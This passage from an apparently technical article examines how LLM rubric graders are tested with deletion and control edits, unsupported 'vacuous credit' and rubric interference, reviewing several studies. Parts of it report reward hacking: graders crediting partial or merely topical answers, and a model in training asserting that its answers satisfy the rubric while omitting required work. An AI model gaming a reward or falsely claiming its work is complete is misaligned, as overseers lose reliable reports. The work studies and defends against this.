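Some criteria cannot fail without another criterion failing too, or cannot be made to fail with a small edit. The tester then has to change the expected verdicts, rewrite the criterion or exclude the case, and should choose between these options before running the grader.

When a reply states the same content twice, the editor must remove both mentions, but the criterion needs no rewriting. Suppose the stent reply ends with "So your first check-up is six months from now, and the next one six months after that". Deleting only the earlier mention leaves the criterion met. This partial edit is still useful as a control, since it removes relevant words and should not change the verdict.

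A criterion might require an answer to give a check-up interval and name the specialist who does the check-up. Removing either part should make the answer fail that criterion. If the tester only deletes both parts together, the test won't detect a grader that accepts an answer with just one of them. Accepting only one part was the largest single type in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, with 32.9% of the cases.

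If the tester controls the rubric, the best remedy is to split the criterion in two. Several systems for building rubrics check for compound criteria before the rubric is used. *APTER* (2026) prompts a model to find criteria that mix several points or overlap, and to mark every criterion as keep, modify or delete. *PReMISE* (2026) has three models vote on whether each item measures a single thing. But splitting changes the scoring. An answer that gives the interval but omits the specialist earned nothing before the split and earns part of the weight after it. A tester who needs results for an existing benchmark should leave the criterion as it is and ablate each part separately.

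Criteria that count things need similar care. If a criterion requires at least three symptoms and the answer names five, the editor has to remove three to make it fail. If any one of several symptoms is enough, the editor has to remove them all.

**One criterion that entails another.** A rubric might contain both "The answer gives a dose" and "The answer gives the correct dose". An answer cannot give the correct dose without giving a dose, so deleting the dose should make both criteria fail. A constructed example with the blood thinner clopidogrel gives these expected verdicts:

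| Text | Gives a dose | Gives the correct dose |
|---|---|---|
| "Take 75 mg of clopidogrel a day" | met | met |
| "Take clopidogrel every day" | **unmet** | **unmet** |
| "Take 750 mg of clopidogrel a day" | met | **unmet** |

Deleting the dose makes both the criterion about giving a dose and the criterion about its correctness fail, so the tester should update both expected verdicts and count both criteria as targets. Otherwise a correct grader would appear to make an off-target error. Substituting a wrong dose tests the correctness criterion alone, but no edit can make the criterion about giving a dose fail alone.

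A criterion's wording can change its logic. If the criterion reads "Any dose in the answer is correct", an answer with no dose arguably meets it, because it contains no incorrect dose. People may reasonably disagree, so the rubric should include a rule for answers with no dose. *RubricArmor* avoids most of these problems by asking for criteria that do not overlap, but this removes the distinction between a missing dose and a wrong one.

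Some criteria are met by the absence of something, such as the earlier one about telling the patient to stop a medicine without asking a doctor. An answer meets this criterion by not giving that advice, so the editor has nothing to delete and must insert the advice instead. Qian and colleagues include such insertions among their edits.

The inserted text must not contradict the rest of the answer. "You can stop your tablets once you feel well" would contradict the advice to keep taking prescribed medication, making the correct verdict on that criterion unclear. "You can stop the aspirin you buy at the pharmacy without asking anyone" does not conflict with that advice. The matching control edit inserts a harmless sentence of the same length. If the rubric gives the fault a negative weight, the verdict on the fault should change from unmet to met.

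**Whole-answer criteria.** Some criteria, such as whether an answer is calm or easy to read, depend on the whole answer. To change the tone, an editor has to rewrite most sentences, which will probably affect other criteria too. The simplest option is to avoid targeting these criteria. If tone matters to the developer, a more concrete criterion may capture part of it, such as "The answer acknowledges that the patient is worried", because an editor can remove an acknowledgment. Some criteria about form can still be targeted. For example, an editor can turn a numbered list into a paragraph without changing any facts.

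An edit aimed at one criterion can change the verdict on a whole-answer criterion, such as length. If the rubric requires 150 to 200 words, deleting a sentence from a 155-word answer should also change the length verdict. Replacing the sentence with vague text of the same length avoids this.

When the original reply only implies some content, whether it meets a criterion depends on the criterion's wording. Suppose a reply tells the patient to book two evenly spaced check-ups each year, which implies a six-month interval without stating it. The reply fails "states the interval in months" but meets "lets the patient work out when to come back". Fan and Yoon make the same point about the criterion on location. A reply that only mentions regional differences can pass "considers the patient's location", but it clearly fails "asks for the patient's location".

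The tester can find these cases by having several people judge the edited answer without seeing the expected verdict. If they disagree, the test would measure the wording of the rubric rather than the grader. The tester should then rewrite the criterion or, if the rubric is fixed, exclude the case and report the number of exclusions. Cases where people agree that the hint is not enough should stay in the test, because inferring unstated content is one of the errors it should detect.

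### Graders may react to odd text

An edited answer may read awkwardly, with a sudden jump or a "but" that has nothing to contrast. If the verdict flips, the grader may have reacted to the awkward text rather than the missing interval.

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain why models give the outputs they do, met this objection earlier. DeYoung and colleagues measured how much a classifier's confidence in its prediction drops when they delete the words that supposedly explain it, and compared this with deleting words at random. On movie reviews, the average drop was 0.187 for words chosen by LIME, a method for estimating which words matter, and 0.058 for random words. For fact-checking, the figures were 0.212 and 0.034. Random deletion had roughly a sixth to a third of the effect of targeted deletion. Some of that effect comes from deleting relevant words by chance. A control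 edit in an ablation test avoids this problem by deliberately leaving the required content intact.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the objection more precise in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. The symbol is out of distribution, meaning that it does not come from the kind of data on which the model was trained. Because the training data did not show what the output for the symbol should be, that output depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of the classifier's weights, and the explanation partly reflects those accidents.

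Their experiments show that the effect can be large. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from inputs to two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, using five methods of removal. All five removed the same words, so any differences in accuracy came from the method. On movie reviews, cutting the words out of the text lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking the model's attention to them. Filling the gaps with words that a language model predicted regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best method, possibly because the new words changed the meaning, which careless grammar repair can also do.

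To fix this, Hase and colleagues added inputs with missing words to the training data. Accuracy on these inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.7 points on average. Scores for how much a prediction depended on the deleted words also fell, by as much as 24 points under one search method. Much of the apparent dependence had therefore come from the inputs being unlike the original training data.

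These numbers do not apply directly to rubric graders. Hase and colleagues removed up to four-fifths of the words and did not repair the grammar. But a stent reply that never mentions an interval is incomplete but otherwise ordinary, and a large language model was trained on many like it. Retraining also doesn't help someone test an existing grader, because it produces a different grader.

If odd text makes a grader more likely to mark criteria as unmet, it also affects the two main measures in opposite ways. It raises the target flip rate, which makes the grader look better than it is, and it adds off-target changes, which look like a failure to keep criteria apart. Oddness is therefore a much better explanation for off-target changes than for high award retention, where the grader keeps awarding credit after an ablation despite any bias toward marking criteria unmet.

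Control edits answer the objection only if they look as odd as the ablations. A tester can check this by mixing ablated and control answers with unedited ones and asking people who haven't seen the originals to pick out the edited texts. If they pick out 40% of the ablations but only 10% of the controls, the controls look too natural, and using them will underestimate the effect of oddness.

Even well-matched controls cannot rule out that the grader is reacting to the answer's lower overall quality, since the required content is usually the most useful part of the answer. The off-target verdicts check for this, because each ablation of one criterion is also a tougher control for all the others.

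A tester can also reverse the direction of the edit, so that the edited version is the one that meets the criterion. In the multiple-choice case, *Rubrics on Trial* takes an answer that justifies option C in a single step and splits the justification into two steps. For the stent example, the tester would find a natural reply with no interval and insert one. Any penalty for odd text now works against the expected change from unmet to met. If the verdict matches the content in both directions, such a penalty cannot explain the result.

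The remaining option is to edit the criterion and leave the answer unchanged. In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations, so that an answer that met the original should fail the reversed version, and vice versa. The grader's verdict changed as it should in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for LLaMA's. Because the answers were not edited, oddities introduced by editing them cannot explain these failures. The reversed criteria may have been awkward or ambiguous, though Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand. The grader was also a small model, so the results are weak evidence about stronger ones.

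## Credit that remains after the required content is gone

The most direct evidence on whether graders withdraw credit comes from Fan and Yoon, who ran a deletion test on two graders that they also used as training rewards. Their term for unsupported credit, Vacuous Credit, has an exact definition:

Vacuous Credit = (w₁m₁e₁ + w₂m₂e₂ + … + wₖmₖeₖ) / P

The sum covers only criteria that require the answer to give information or perform an action. For each one, w is the weight, m is 1 if the grader marks the criterion as met, and e is 1 if the answer leaves out the required content completely. P is the total weight of all criteria that describe something desirable. If the reply to the stent patient lacks a check-up interval and the grader still marks that criterion as met, the Vacuous Credit is 1.0/3.0, or 0.33. Subtracting it from the reward of 1.00 gives the 0.67 that the reply deserves.

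Fan and Yoon's formula doesn't count credit for a half-met criterion, because an answer that contains part of the required content has e = 0. It also excludes requirements that a rubric phrases as faults, such as "fails to ask where the patient lives", although a grader that overlooks the omission also gives undeserved credit. The grading prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* covers such items by stating that leaving out something the item calls for is itself the fault.

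### The deletion test

Fan and Yoon started from 1,000 answers that a model had produced during training and that had been judged correct. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each. For one, it removed all the information or actions needed to satisfy the target criterion and kept the generic statements. For the control, it removed generic statements and kept the required content. The two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, then scored the intact answer and both edited versions with the same prompt as in training.

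| Grader | Awards kept after deleting required content | Awards kept after deleting generic statements | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% | 11.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% | 25.2 points |

An ideal grader would have a content effect of 100 points. GPT-4o-mini withdrew 18.0% of its awards when the required content was removed and 6.9% when only generic statements were removed, so more than a third of its withdrawals would probably have happened after any cut. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures are 30.2% and 5.0%, so only about a sixth of its withdrawals are of that kind. GPT-5.4-mini did better on both measures, but it still kept about seven in ten of its awards after the required content was removed.

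Fan and Yoon give no confidence intervals, but sampling error is a minor concern here. If each percentage comes from 1,000 independent targets, the 95% interval runs from 80% to 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67% to 73% for GPT-5.4-mini. The actual intervals are probably somewhat wider, because award retention counts only targets that the grader credited in the intact answer, and several training answers may respond to the same question.

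More importantly, the paper doesn't report whether the two deletions removed similar amounts of text. If GPT-5.5 cut more words when removing the required content than it cut from the controls, some of the content effect comes from the size of the cut. The graders would then depend on the required content even less than the table suggests.

The paper also reports verdicts only on the target criterion. Without verdicts on the other criteria, readers can't tell whether GPT-5.4-mini withdrew 30.2% of its awards because it detected the missing content or because it marked down the whole answer.

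### From a kept award to an undeserved one

Fan and Yoon conclude that the kept awards are Vacuous Credit. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The edited answer no longer contains the required content.
2. The criterion really does require that content.
3. The grader's verdict of met is more than an accident of one run.

If all three hold, the grader cannot have based its verdict on the required content, because the edited answer no longer contains any.

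If a grader still gives credit after the required content is deleted, that content was not necessary for the credit. It may still have influenced the grade on the intact answer. A grader might credit the intact stent reply because it says "every six months", and credit the edited one because it still says that schedules differ between regions. Even so, this is a problem for a training reward, since the model can earn the credit without ever giving an interval.

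Some of the awards may also have been undeserved before the edit. Fan and Yoon chose answers that already had a favorable verdict, and they don't report an independent check that the required content was there. Where it was missing from the start, GPT-5.5 had nothing to delete, so the edit changed nothing relevant and the grader kept the award. That credit is still unsupported, but the error predates the edit and is weak evidence of how the grader responds to a deletion.

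The paper describes no check that GPT-5.5's edits actually removed the content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often deletions fail. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of one known fact from each of 126 clinical notes. A panel of models from different developers then checked the edited notes and accepted only 71 (56%). Most of the rejected notes still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. Clinical notes often repeat facts. Of 1,791 facts, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place, as did 51.6% of the critical details that a note-taker could plausibly get wrong.

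Suppose GPT-5.5 failed just as often, and left the required content in place in 44% of its deletions. This is a pessimistic guess, since some of the rejected notes were merely awkward and a chat reply is probably less repetitive than a clinical note. On the failed deletions, a verdict of met is correct, and the graders should keep it about as often as they did after the control edits. The retention on the valid deletions is then

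corrected retention = (R − f × C) / (1 − f)

where R is the observed retention, f the share of failed deletions and C the retention after control edits. For GPT-4o-mini this gives (0.820 − 0.44 × 0.931)/0.56, or 73%. For GPT-5.4-mini it gives 50%. The failure would look less severe, but it would still be large.

**Did the criterion require it?** A small change in wording can change which verdict is correct, as with the criterion on the patient's location. Fan and Yoon let a model reword unclear criteria during training, and by the end it had changed 45.2% of the 10,448 HealthBench criteria at least once. That figure overstates how many were loosely worded, because some changes only relabeled how a criterion applied to a variant of the question. But it suggests that loose wording is common even in a rubric written by physicians.

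When a rubric's wording is loose, experts don't agree on the correct verdict either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar-exam essay that reasoned correctly from the decisive section of the law but never named it. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. The grading regulation did not specify whether a missing citation should move an essay to a lower band or only lower its score within a band. Three language models gave the essay scores in between, and all three named the missing section in their justifications, supplying it from their own knowledge. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on which examiner is right.

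A grading prompt can also make part of a criterion optional. The prompt in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* does not require an answer to contain every example that a criterion lists after "such as" or "including". The criterion is therefore still met if an editor deletes one example from the answer and leaves another.

Other criteria have no required content to delete. The same paper used a language model to sort HealthBench's criteria by what they require. Style and communication made up 8.6% of the total weight, and avoiding errors or unwanted content made up another 22.5%. A criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" is usually still met after a deletion, so the credit is correct. Fan and Yoon exclude criteria about faults from their definition of Vacuous Credit, but they don't explain how they chose the targets for the deletion test.

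The weakest of the three objections is that the grader marked criteria as met by chance. Fan and Yoon report no repeat gradings, but even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least steady of the graders discussed earlier, changed at most about 10% of its verdicts on identical text. If one in ten verdicts that should have been unmet came out as met by chance, that would explain about 10 of GPT-4o-mini's 82 points.

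One calculation can test the first two objections together, because both graders read the same edited answers. Let f now be the share of edited answers that still met their criterion for any reason, whether leftover content, loose wording or a criterion that no deletion could make an answer fail. f would have to be 0.698/0.950, or 73%, to explain all of GPT-5.4-mini's retention. At that value, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, would still have kept 51% of its awards on the remaining answers, which no longer met their criterion. The calculation assumes that both graders credited roughly the same targets in the intact answers.

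The data alone cannot rule out the extreme case for GPT-5.4-mini, although a 73% failure rate for GPT-5.5 seems unlikely. People could settle this by reading 100 of the edited answers to estimate f to within about 10 points.

A tester can also ask the grader to quote the text that supports each credit it still gives after the deletion. *OPD Before RL* (2026), a paper on preparing models for rubric-based training, uses a revised prompt to catch undeserved credit by requiring a supporting quotation for every content criterion the grader credits. A criterion loses its credit if the quotation is missing, is only a heading, or asks for an answer without providing one. In a deletion test, if the quotation contains the required content, the edit probably failed to remove it. If the quotation is a generic statement, the problem is probably in the grader or the wording of the criterion. Asking for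 quotations may change the verdicts, so the tester should record the verdicts first and request quotations in a separate pass.

### Answers written to pass and answers written to fail

Bagaria and colleagues tested how well they could predict a grader's verdicts without seeing any answers. They collected their small grader's verdicts on four models' answers to HealthBench questions, then trained a classifier to predict those verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. On criteria it had not seen, the classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.50 for always guessing the more common verdict. They found a similar pattern on a benchmark of research questions outside medicine.

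This does not yet show that the grader neglects the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If a criterion asks for a rare detail, most answers will fail it, and a classifier can learn this from the criterion's wording. Training the same classifier on physicians' verdicts would be a useful comparison. If it predicted those equally well, the result would be evidence about the difficulty of the criteria, not about the grader.

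Bagaria and colleagues recognized this objection and ran their paired experiments to meet it. For the first, which used 493 pairs of satisfying and violating answers, the full counts are more informative than the 37.7% of verdicts that reversed as expected:

| | Violating answer marked met | Violating answer marked unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfying answer marked met** | 107 | 186 |
| **Satisfying answer marked unmet** | 88 | 112 |

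The grader credited 195 of the 493 violating answers, or 39.6%, and 293 of the satisfying ones, or 59.4%. The difference of about 20 points resembles a content effect. (The paper gives 39.6% as the share of pairs whose verdict did not change. By its own formula that share is 219 of 493, or 44.4%, so the published number seems to count the credited violating answers instead.)

Of the 293 pairs in which the satisfying answer received credit, the violating answer also received it in 107, or 36.5%. This is the closest equivalent to award retention, but it does not show that this small model is a better grader than GPT-4o-mini, because the tests differed. Fan and Yoon deleted some content from an answer and left the rest unchanged, whereas each violating answer here was a new text written to fail.

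The counts also give little evidence that a criterion's wording determines the verdict. If it did, the two answers would tend to receive credit on the same criteria. But the violating answer received credit slightly less often when the satisfying answer had received it (36.5%) than when it had not (44.0%), and the difference is small enough to be chance.

The 88 pairs in which the verdict reversed the wrong way are also hard to explain if the grader looks only at the criterion. Randomness in the grading could have produced them, since Bagaria and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, where a model often gives different outputs for the same input, and they don't report grading any answer twice. Poor answers could also have produced them. The small model that wrote the answers may often have tried and failed to meet a demanding clinical criterion, and the grader would then be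 right to mark the "satisfying" answer as unmet.

The second experiment, which reversed the criterion and kept the answer, produced even fewer of the expected verdict reversals, but few of its failures involved unsupported credit. Of the 1,000 verdicts on Gemma's answers, 824 were unmet for both the original and the reversed criterion, and only 8 were met for both. For LLaMA, the counts were 646 and 31.

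A grader can also be right to mark both a criterion and its reversal as unmet. Suppose a criterion says "tells the patient to keep taking prescribed medication" and its reversal says "tells the patient to stop taking prescribed medication". A reply that never mentions medication meets neither. Exactly one of the two must be met only if the reversal reads "does not tell the patient to keep taking prescribed medication". Bagaria and colleagues do not report whether each pair was exhaustive in this way.

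Their only remaining evidence for unsupported credit is the 195 violating answers that received credit. This evidence is weak because the grader is small and the quality of the answers is uncertain. It agrees in direction with Fan and Yoon's results but adds little information about the size of the effect.

### How graders come to credit what is missing

Neither experiment shows what prompted the graders to give the credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes the largest attempt to find out, classifying 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from four training runs, two in medicine and two in science. It included a criterion when the training grader newly credited it and three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) all judged it unmet.

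The cases fall into three groups of similar size, each with two sub-types. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 34.6%, it treated something implicit in the answer as stated. In 29.4%, it matched the answer to the criterion too loosely. The examples below are constructed for the stent patient. The shares for short lists and substituted concepts are calculated by subtracting the other sub-type's share from the group total.

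| Group | Sub-type | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | One condition missing | 32.9% | Gives the interval and names who does the check-up | The interval only |
| Partial | List too short | 3.1% | Names at least three warning symptoms | Chest pain only |
| Implicit | Claim inferred | 17.9% | Says to keep taking prescribed medication | "Your tablets are an important part of recovery" |
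| Implicit | Support missing | 16.6% | Says not to stop the blood thinner and explains why | The advice without a reason |
| Imprecise | Concept substituted | 8.3% | Names symptoms of a blocked stent | Common side effects of the tablets |
| Imprecise | Topic only | 21.1% | Gives a check-up interval | A paragraph on why check-ups matter |

Only some of these would count as Vacuous Credit. In a little over half of the total, the answer gives part of the required content, either one of two required facts or the advice without the reason. A test that deletes everything a criterion asks for, as Fan and Yoon's did, therefore does not directly measure the most common error in this collection.

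The graders accepted partial answers despite a clear instruction not to. Their prompt told them to consider every part of a criterion and to "only return true if all of the criteria are met". They broke this rule often enough to make the missing condition the largest sub-type.

Rao and Callison-Burch found a related problem when grading students' chemistry answers. On one criterion about a partial explanation, Cohen's kappa between their grader and the human marker was −0.385, meaning they agreed less often than chance would predict. The grader tended to credit partial explanations that the human had rejected. On another question, which asked students to find errors in a classmate's answer, kappa was above 0.76 for six of the seven criteria. Graders seem to do much better when it is clear what counts as enough.

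A capable model usually knows what a good answer would contain, so it can easily read that content into a text that only hints at it. The graders of the Thai bar-exam essay did something similar when they supplied the missing section number themselves. Omissions are also easy to overlook because there is nothing in the text for the model to react to.

Fox and colleagues gave graders pairs of clinical notes, one clean and one with a single error, and counted how often the flawed note got the lower score. Across eight grader designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only between 0.50 (chance) and 0.63 when it was an omission. They also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted errors, so people may not share this weakness.

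Those graders had to notice that something was missing, while a rubric tells the grader what to look for. Fox and colleagues found that a grader began to detect omissions when it first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked the note for each one. The better of their two methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean notes. Part of the shortfall comes from facts that survived elsewhere in the note, and part may come from the listing step, which a rubric makes unnecessary. A rubric grader should therefore do better, but it may still miss the absence of an item that the rubric names.

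**Loose matching.** Fan and Yoon's edited answers resemble the examples in the last two rows of the table, with the specific content gone but generic statements on the same topic still there. Topic matching is therefore a plausible explanation for the credit their graders still awarded. Their test can't confirm this, because GPT-5.5 never removed both the generic statements and the required content from the same answer. If a grader withdrew credit only after both were removed, the generic statements must have been enough to earn it.

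The shares in the table call for some caution. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each error, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano assigned the diagnosis to a sub-type. According to the paper's description of the prompt, GPT-5.4 received the criterion and the graders' explanations but not the answer itself. Its diagnoses therefore depend on explanations that may not reflect what produced the verdicts. The team interprets the similar mix of errors in weak and strong graders as a sign of a general limit on checking rubrics. The similarity could also reflect the tendencies of GPT-5.4, which diagnosed all the errors.

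Some of the 53,447 credits may have been correct. When the team compared the panel's unanimous rejections with experts' verdicts on other answers, macro F1 was about 80%. That is similar to the agreement between human graders, but the panel could still have made a fair number of mistakes.

An answer can also get credit by stating that it meets the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, a model in training increasingly asserted that its answers satisfied the rubric while leaving out the derivation or explanation the question had asked for, and the grader could still give these answers high scores. Ordinary deletions would miss this shortcut because they remove content without adding a claim. A tester can cover it with another edit that replaces the required content with a claim that it is present. In the stent reply, this would mean replacing "most patients have a check-up every six months in the first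 year" with "the recommended check-up interval is included in this reply".

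## Verdicts on other criteria that change when they should not

Fan and Yoon's results cover only the target criterion. Qian and colleagues scored the full list of verdicts on each edited answer, in a wider study of what makes a rubric work.

### A test that scores the whole list

They took 1,500 questions, half from HealthBench and half from RubricBench, and arranged each question's criteria by hand into a tree, with related criteria under a shared heading. In the stent rubric, the check-up interval might go under "follow-up care". Besides the edits already described, which broke either one criterion or several under different headings, they made 1,482 edits that broke several criteria under the same heading.

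Two graders, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, judged the edited answers in three ways. Flat grading is isolated grading without the tree. Path grading is also isolated, but the prompt includes the headings above the criterion. In tree grading, the grader works down from the top and examines only the criteria under headings where it suspects a fault. The exact-match rates were:

| Grader | Criteria broken | Flat | Tree | Path |
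|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | One | 26.84% | 26.78% | 30.77% |
| DeepSeek | Several, same heading | 11.67% | 10.73% | 12.21% |
| DeepSeek | Several, different headings | 23.92% | 16.44% | 28.18% |
| Llama | One | 33.91% | 32.35% | 37.25% |
| Llama | Several, same heading | 14.17% | 13.73% | 16.46% |
| Llama | Several, different headings | 40.60% | 38.45% | 41.94% |

With flat grading, DeepSeek judged every criterion correctly for about one in four of the answers with a single broken criterion, and Llama did so for about one in three. Tree grading never improved the results. A tree grader that wrongly passes a heading skips the criteria below it, so one early mistake can make it miss several broken criteria.

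Path grading beat flat grading in every row, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. Headings may help by making clear what a criterion is about. For example, a grader that sees the heading "follow-up care" above the criterion "gives an interval" is less likely to accept the interval between two tablet doses.

The headings also make the prompt longer, which might itself have an effect. As a control, Qian and colleagues replaced the intermediate headings with mismatched ones from the same level of the tree. They compared the two versions on a random half of the answers, then again on another random half. The mismatched headings lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but never by more than 2 points. For DeepSeek with one broken criterion, accuracy changed by −0.13 and +0.27 points, so the meaning of the headings made no detectable difference there.

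DeepSeek's scores in that row also don't match its result on the full set. With the correct headings, it scored 23.77% on one half and 21.23% on the other, compared with 30.77% on the full set. The percentages are consistent with samples of 749 answers, exactly half of the 1,498 with one broken criterion, and a random half should score within about 2 points of the whole. Both scores are below the 26.84% for flat grading. Something else probably differed between the runs, which makes DeepSeek's gain of 3.93 points over flat grading doubtful. In the other rows, the wrong headings lowered scores by 0.4 to 2.0 points, so meaningful headings probably help a little.

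### Two kinds of error in one number

A score of 27% sounds like a grader that rarely notices missing content, but exact match doesn't separate missed targets from false alarms on other criteria. The four constructed graders below all score 27% on a rubric of 11 criteria with one broken, assuming that their errors are independent:

| Constructed grader | Broken criteria it fails | Other criteria it passes | Exact match |
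|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks most missing content | 27% | 100% | 27% |
| Makes both errors | 60% | 92.3% | 27% |
| Raises false alarms only | 100% | 87.7% | 27% |
| Is equally accurate on everything | 88.7% | 88.7% | 27% |

If used as a training reward, the grader in the first row would give a lot of unsupported credit. The grader in the third row would give no credit for the broken criteria, but it would withhold about an eighth of the credit that answers had earned. A developer would need to fix different problems in each grader, and the exact-match score does not show which.

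The score also doesn't show whether any off-target verdict changed, and Qian and colleagues don't report the graders' verdicts on the unedited answers. Suppose a grader wrongly fails the intact stent reply on warning symptoms, and does so again after someone deletes the interval. Its list is wrong, even though the edit didn't change that verdict. The grader in the last row of the table could be making the same errors before and after every edit.

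Llama was right 33.91% of the time when an edit broke one criterion, 40.60% when it broke criteria under different headings, and 14.17% when it broke several under the same heading. No fixed pair of false-alarm and miss rates fits all three results. A higher false-alarm rate than miss rate could explain the rise from 33.91% to 40.60%, since each additional broken criterion leaves one fewer on which to raise a false alarm, but it would also have raised the score for several broken criteria under the same heading. Those edits must have been harder to judge in some way, perhaps because Llama noticed one fault and missed its neighbors, or because it also failed a related criterion that was still met.

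To tell these possibilities apart, a tester needs to know how often each kind of edit flips the verdict on the target criterion and how often it changes verdicts on other criteria. The tester also needs the second rate separately for criteria that share a heading with the target and for those that don't. Qian and colleagues have released their edited answers and rubric trees, so anyone could compute the missing rates by running a grader on them.

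### An earlier test with separate results

An older experiment reports the two errors separately. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a small open model trained for grading. All three models are now outdated. They also gave numerical scores for broad qualities such as fluency rather than checklist verdicts, but the experiment's design is close to an ablation test.

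GPT-3.5's scores for different qualities of a summary correlated with one another much more strongly than human experts' scores did. To find out why, Hu and colleagues defined 11 qualities and designed 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality and any broader quality that includes it. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts. Forty annotators checked a sample, with four judgments on each item. When they had detailed definitions, they agreed with the expected effects in 94.4% of cases.

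The table gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for four of the edits:

| Edit | Drop in the target quality | Drop in an unrelated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Contradict facts in the source | Non-contradiction: 3.68 | Grammaticality: 2.78 |
| Misspell words | Grammaticality: 3.65 | Non-contradiction: 1.22 |
| Swap sentences | Coherence: 0.15 | Grammaticality: 0.17 |
| Delete a sentence | Informativeness: 0.11 | Fluency: 0.05 |

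When a summary contradicted its source in grammatical sentences, GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar score by three-quarters as much as its non-contradiction score. Deleting a whole sentence barely affected the informativeness score. GPT-3.5 therefore lowered its scores for unrelated qualities when a fault was conspicuous, and overlooked missing content.

In an ablation test, a stronger model can be better at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at leaving the others unchanged, as GPT-4 was compared with GPT-3.5.

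Hu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Telling the model to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Asking it to list relevant problems first, or to check its own evaluation afterward, helped somewhat more in some cases but not in general. GPT-3.5 remained sensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the prompt gave no criterion, so unclear definitions were not the main cause.

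Their scoring formula takes one criterion at a time, as does flat grading in the newer test. Isolated grading therefore doesn't prevent off-target errors.

### When only the accompanying criteria change

The effect of other criteria is easiest to measure with the answer held fixed. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* calls it rubric interference when the verdict on one criterion depends on which others accompany it. The paper defines four operations on the rubric, none of which should change a verdict:

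- **Expansion** compares the verdict on a criterion graded alone with the verdict on it in joint grading.
- **Subsetting** compares verdicts in a small set of criteria with verdicts in a larger set that contains it.
- **Reordering** puts the same criteria in a different order.
- **Noise injection** adds criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

On HealthBench, with at most ten criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B's isolated and joint verdicts agreed on 88.7% of criteria, but they agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time for every model in the experiment, so random variation between runs can explain at most a small part of the disagreement.

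The two percentages describe nearly the same fact. If each of ten verdicts agrees with probability 0.887, and the disagreements are independent, all ten agree with probability

0.887¹⁰ = 0.30

or 30%. The observed 36% is a little higher, partly because some rubrics have fewer than ten criteria. At 8 criteria, the same calculation gives 38%. The test set was also small. The team split 500 conversations in a ratio of 8:1:1 for training, validation and testing, which leaves 50 for the test. The 36% is therefore 18 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 49%. Repeat runs that agree on 98% of criteria would still match fully on about 82% of ten-criterion rubrics, so interference is clearly larger than noise on either measure.

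The paper also reports what happens when the grader judges random sets of 2, 4 or 8 criteria together. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, simple multiplication predicts the full matches well:

| Criteria graded together | Agreement with isolated verdicts | Full matches predicted | Full matches observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 79.6% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60.0% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35.0% |

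For this model and benchmark, nearly all of the interference is already present when one other criterion is added to the target. Agreement on a single criterion hardly changes between two and eight criteria, even though full matches fall by more than half. Looking only at full matches would therefore give the false impression that interference grows steeply with the length of the rubric.

But for Llama-3.1-8B on HealthBench, agreement with the isolated verdicts fell from 79.7% when two criteria were graded together to 73.3% with eight. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions where graders score each criterion from 0 to 4, agreement for Qwen3-32B fell from 83.7% to 76.0%.

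Reordering had almost as much effect as moving from isolated to joint grading. Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench agreed 90.0% of the time when the team shuffled the criteria and 89.2% when it added unrelated ones. Neither the order of the list nor an unrelated criterion can be evidence about the answer, so these changes are harder to defend than those from expansion, where a related criterion might occasionally help the grader understand what the rubric's writer meant.

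### Training a grader to ignore the other criteria

To reduce interference, the team trained joint verdicts to follow the grader's own isolated reasoning. The method needs no human labels, because a copy of the grader serves as its teacher:

1. The grader judges an answer against the whole rubric, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
2. A program splits the output into the separate analyses.
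3. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the grader, processes each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt and assigns probabilities to the words.
4. Training moves the grader's probabilities toward the teacher's.

A second training term preserves the format of the output, and the team shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds unrelated ones during training. On HealthBench, the results before and after training were:

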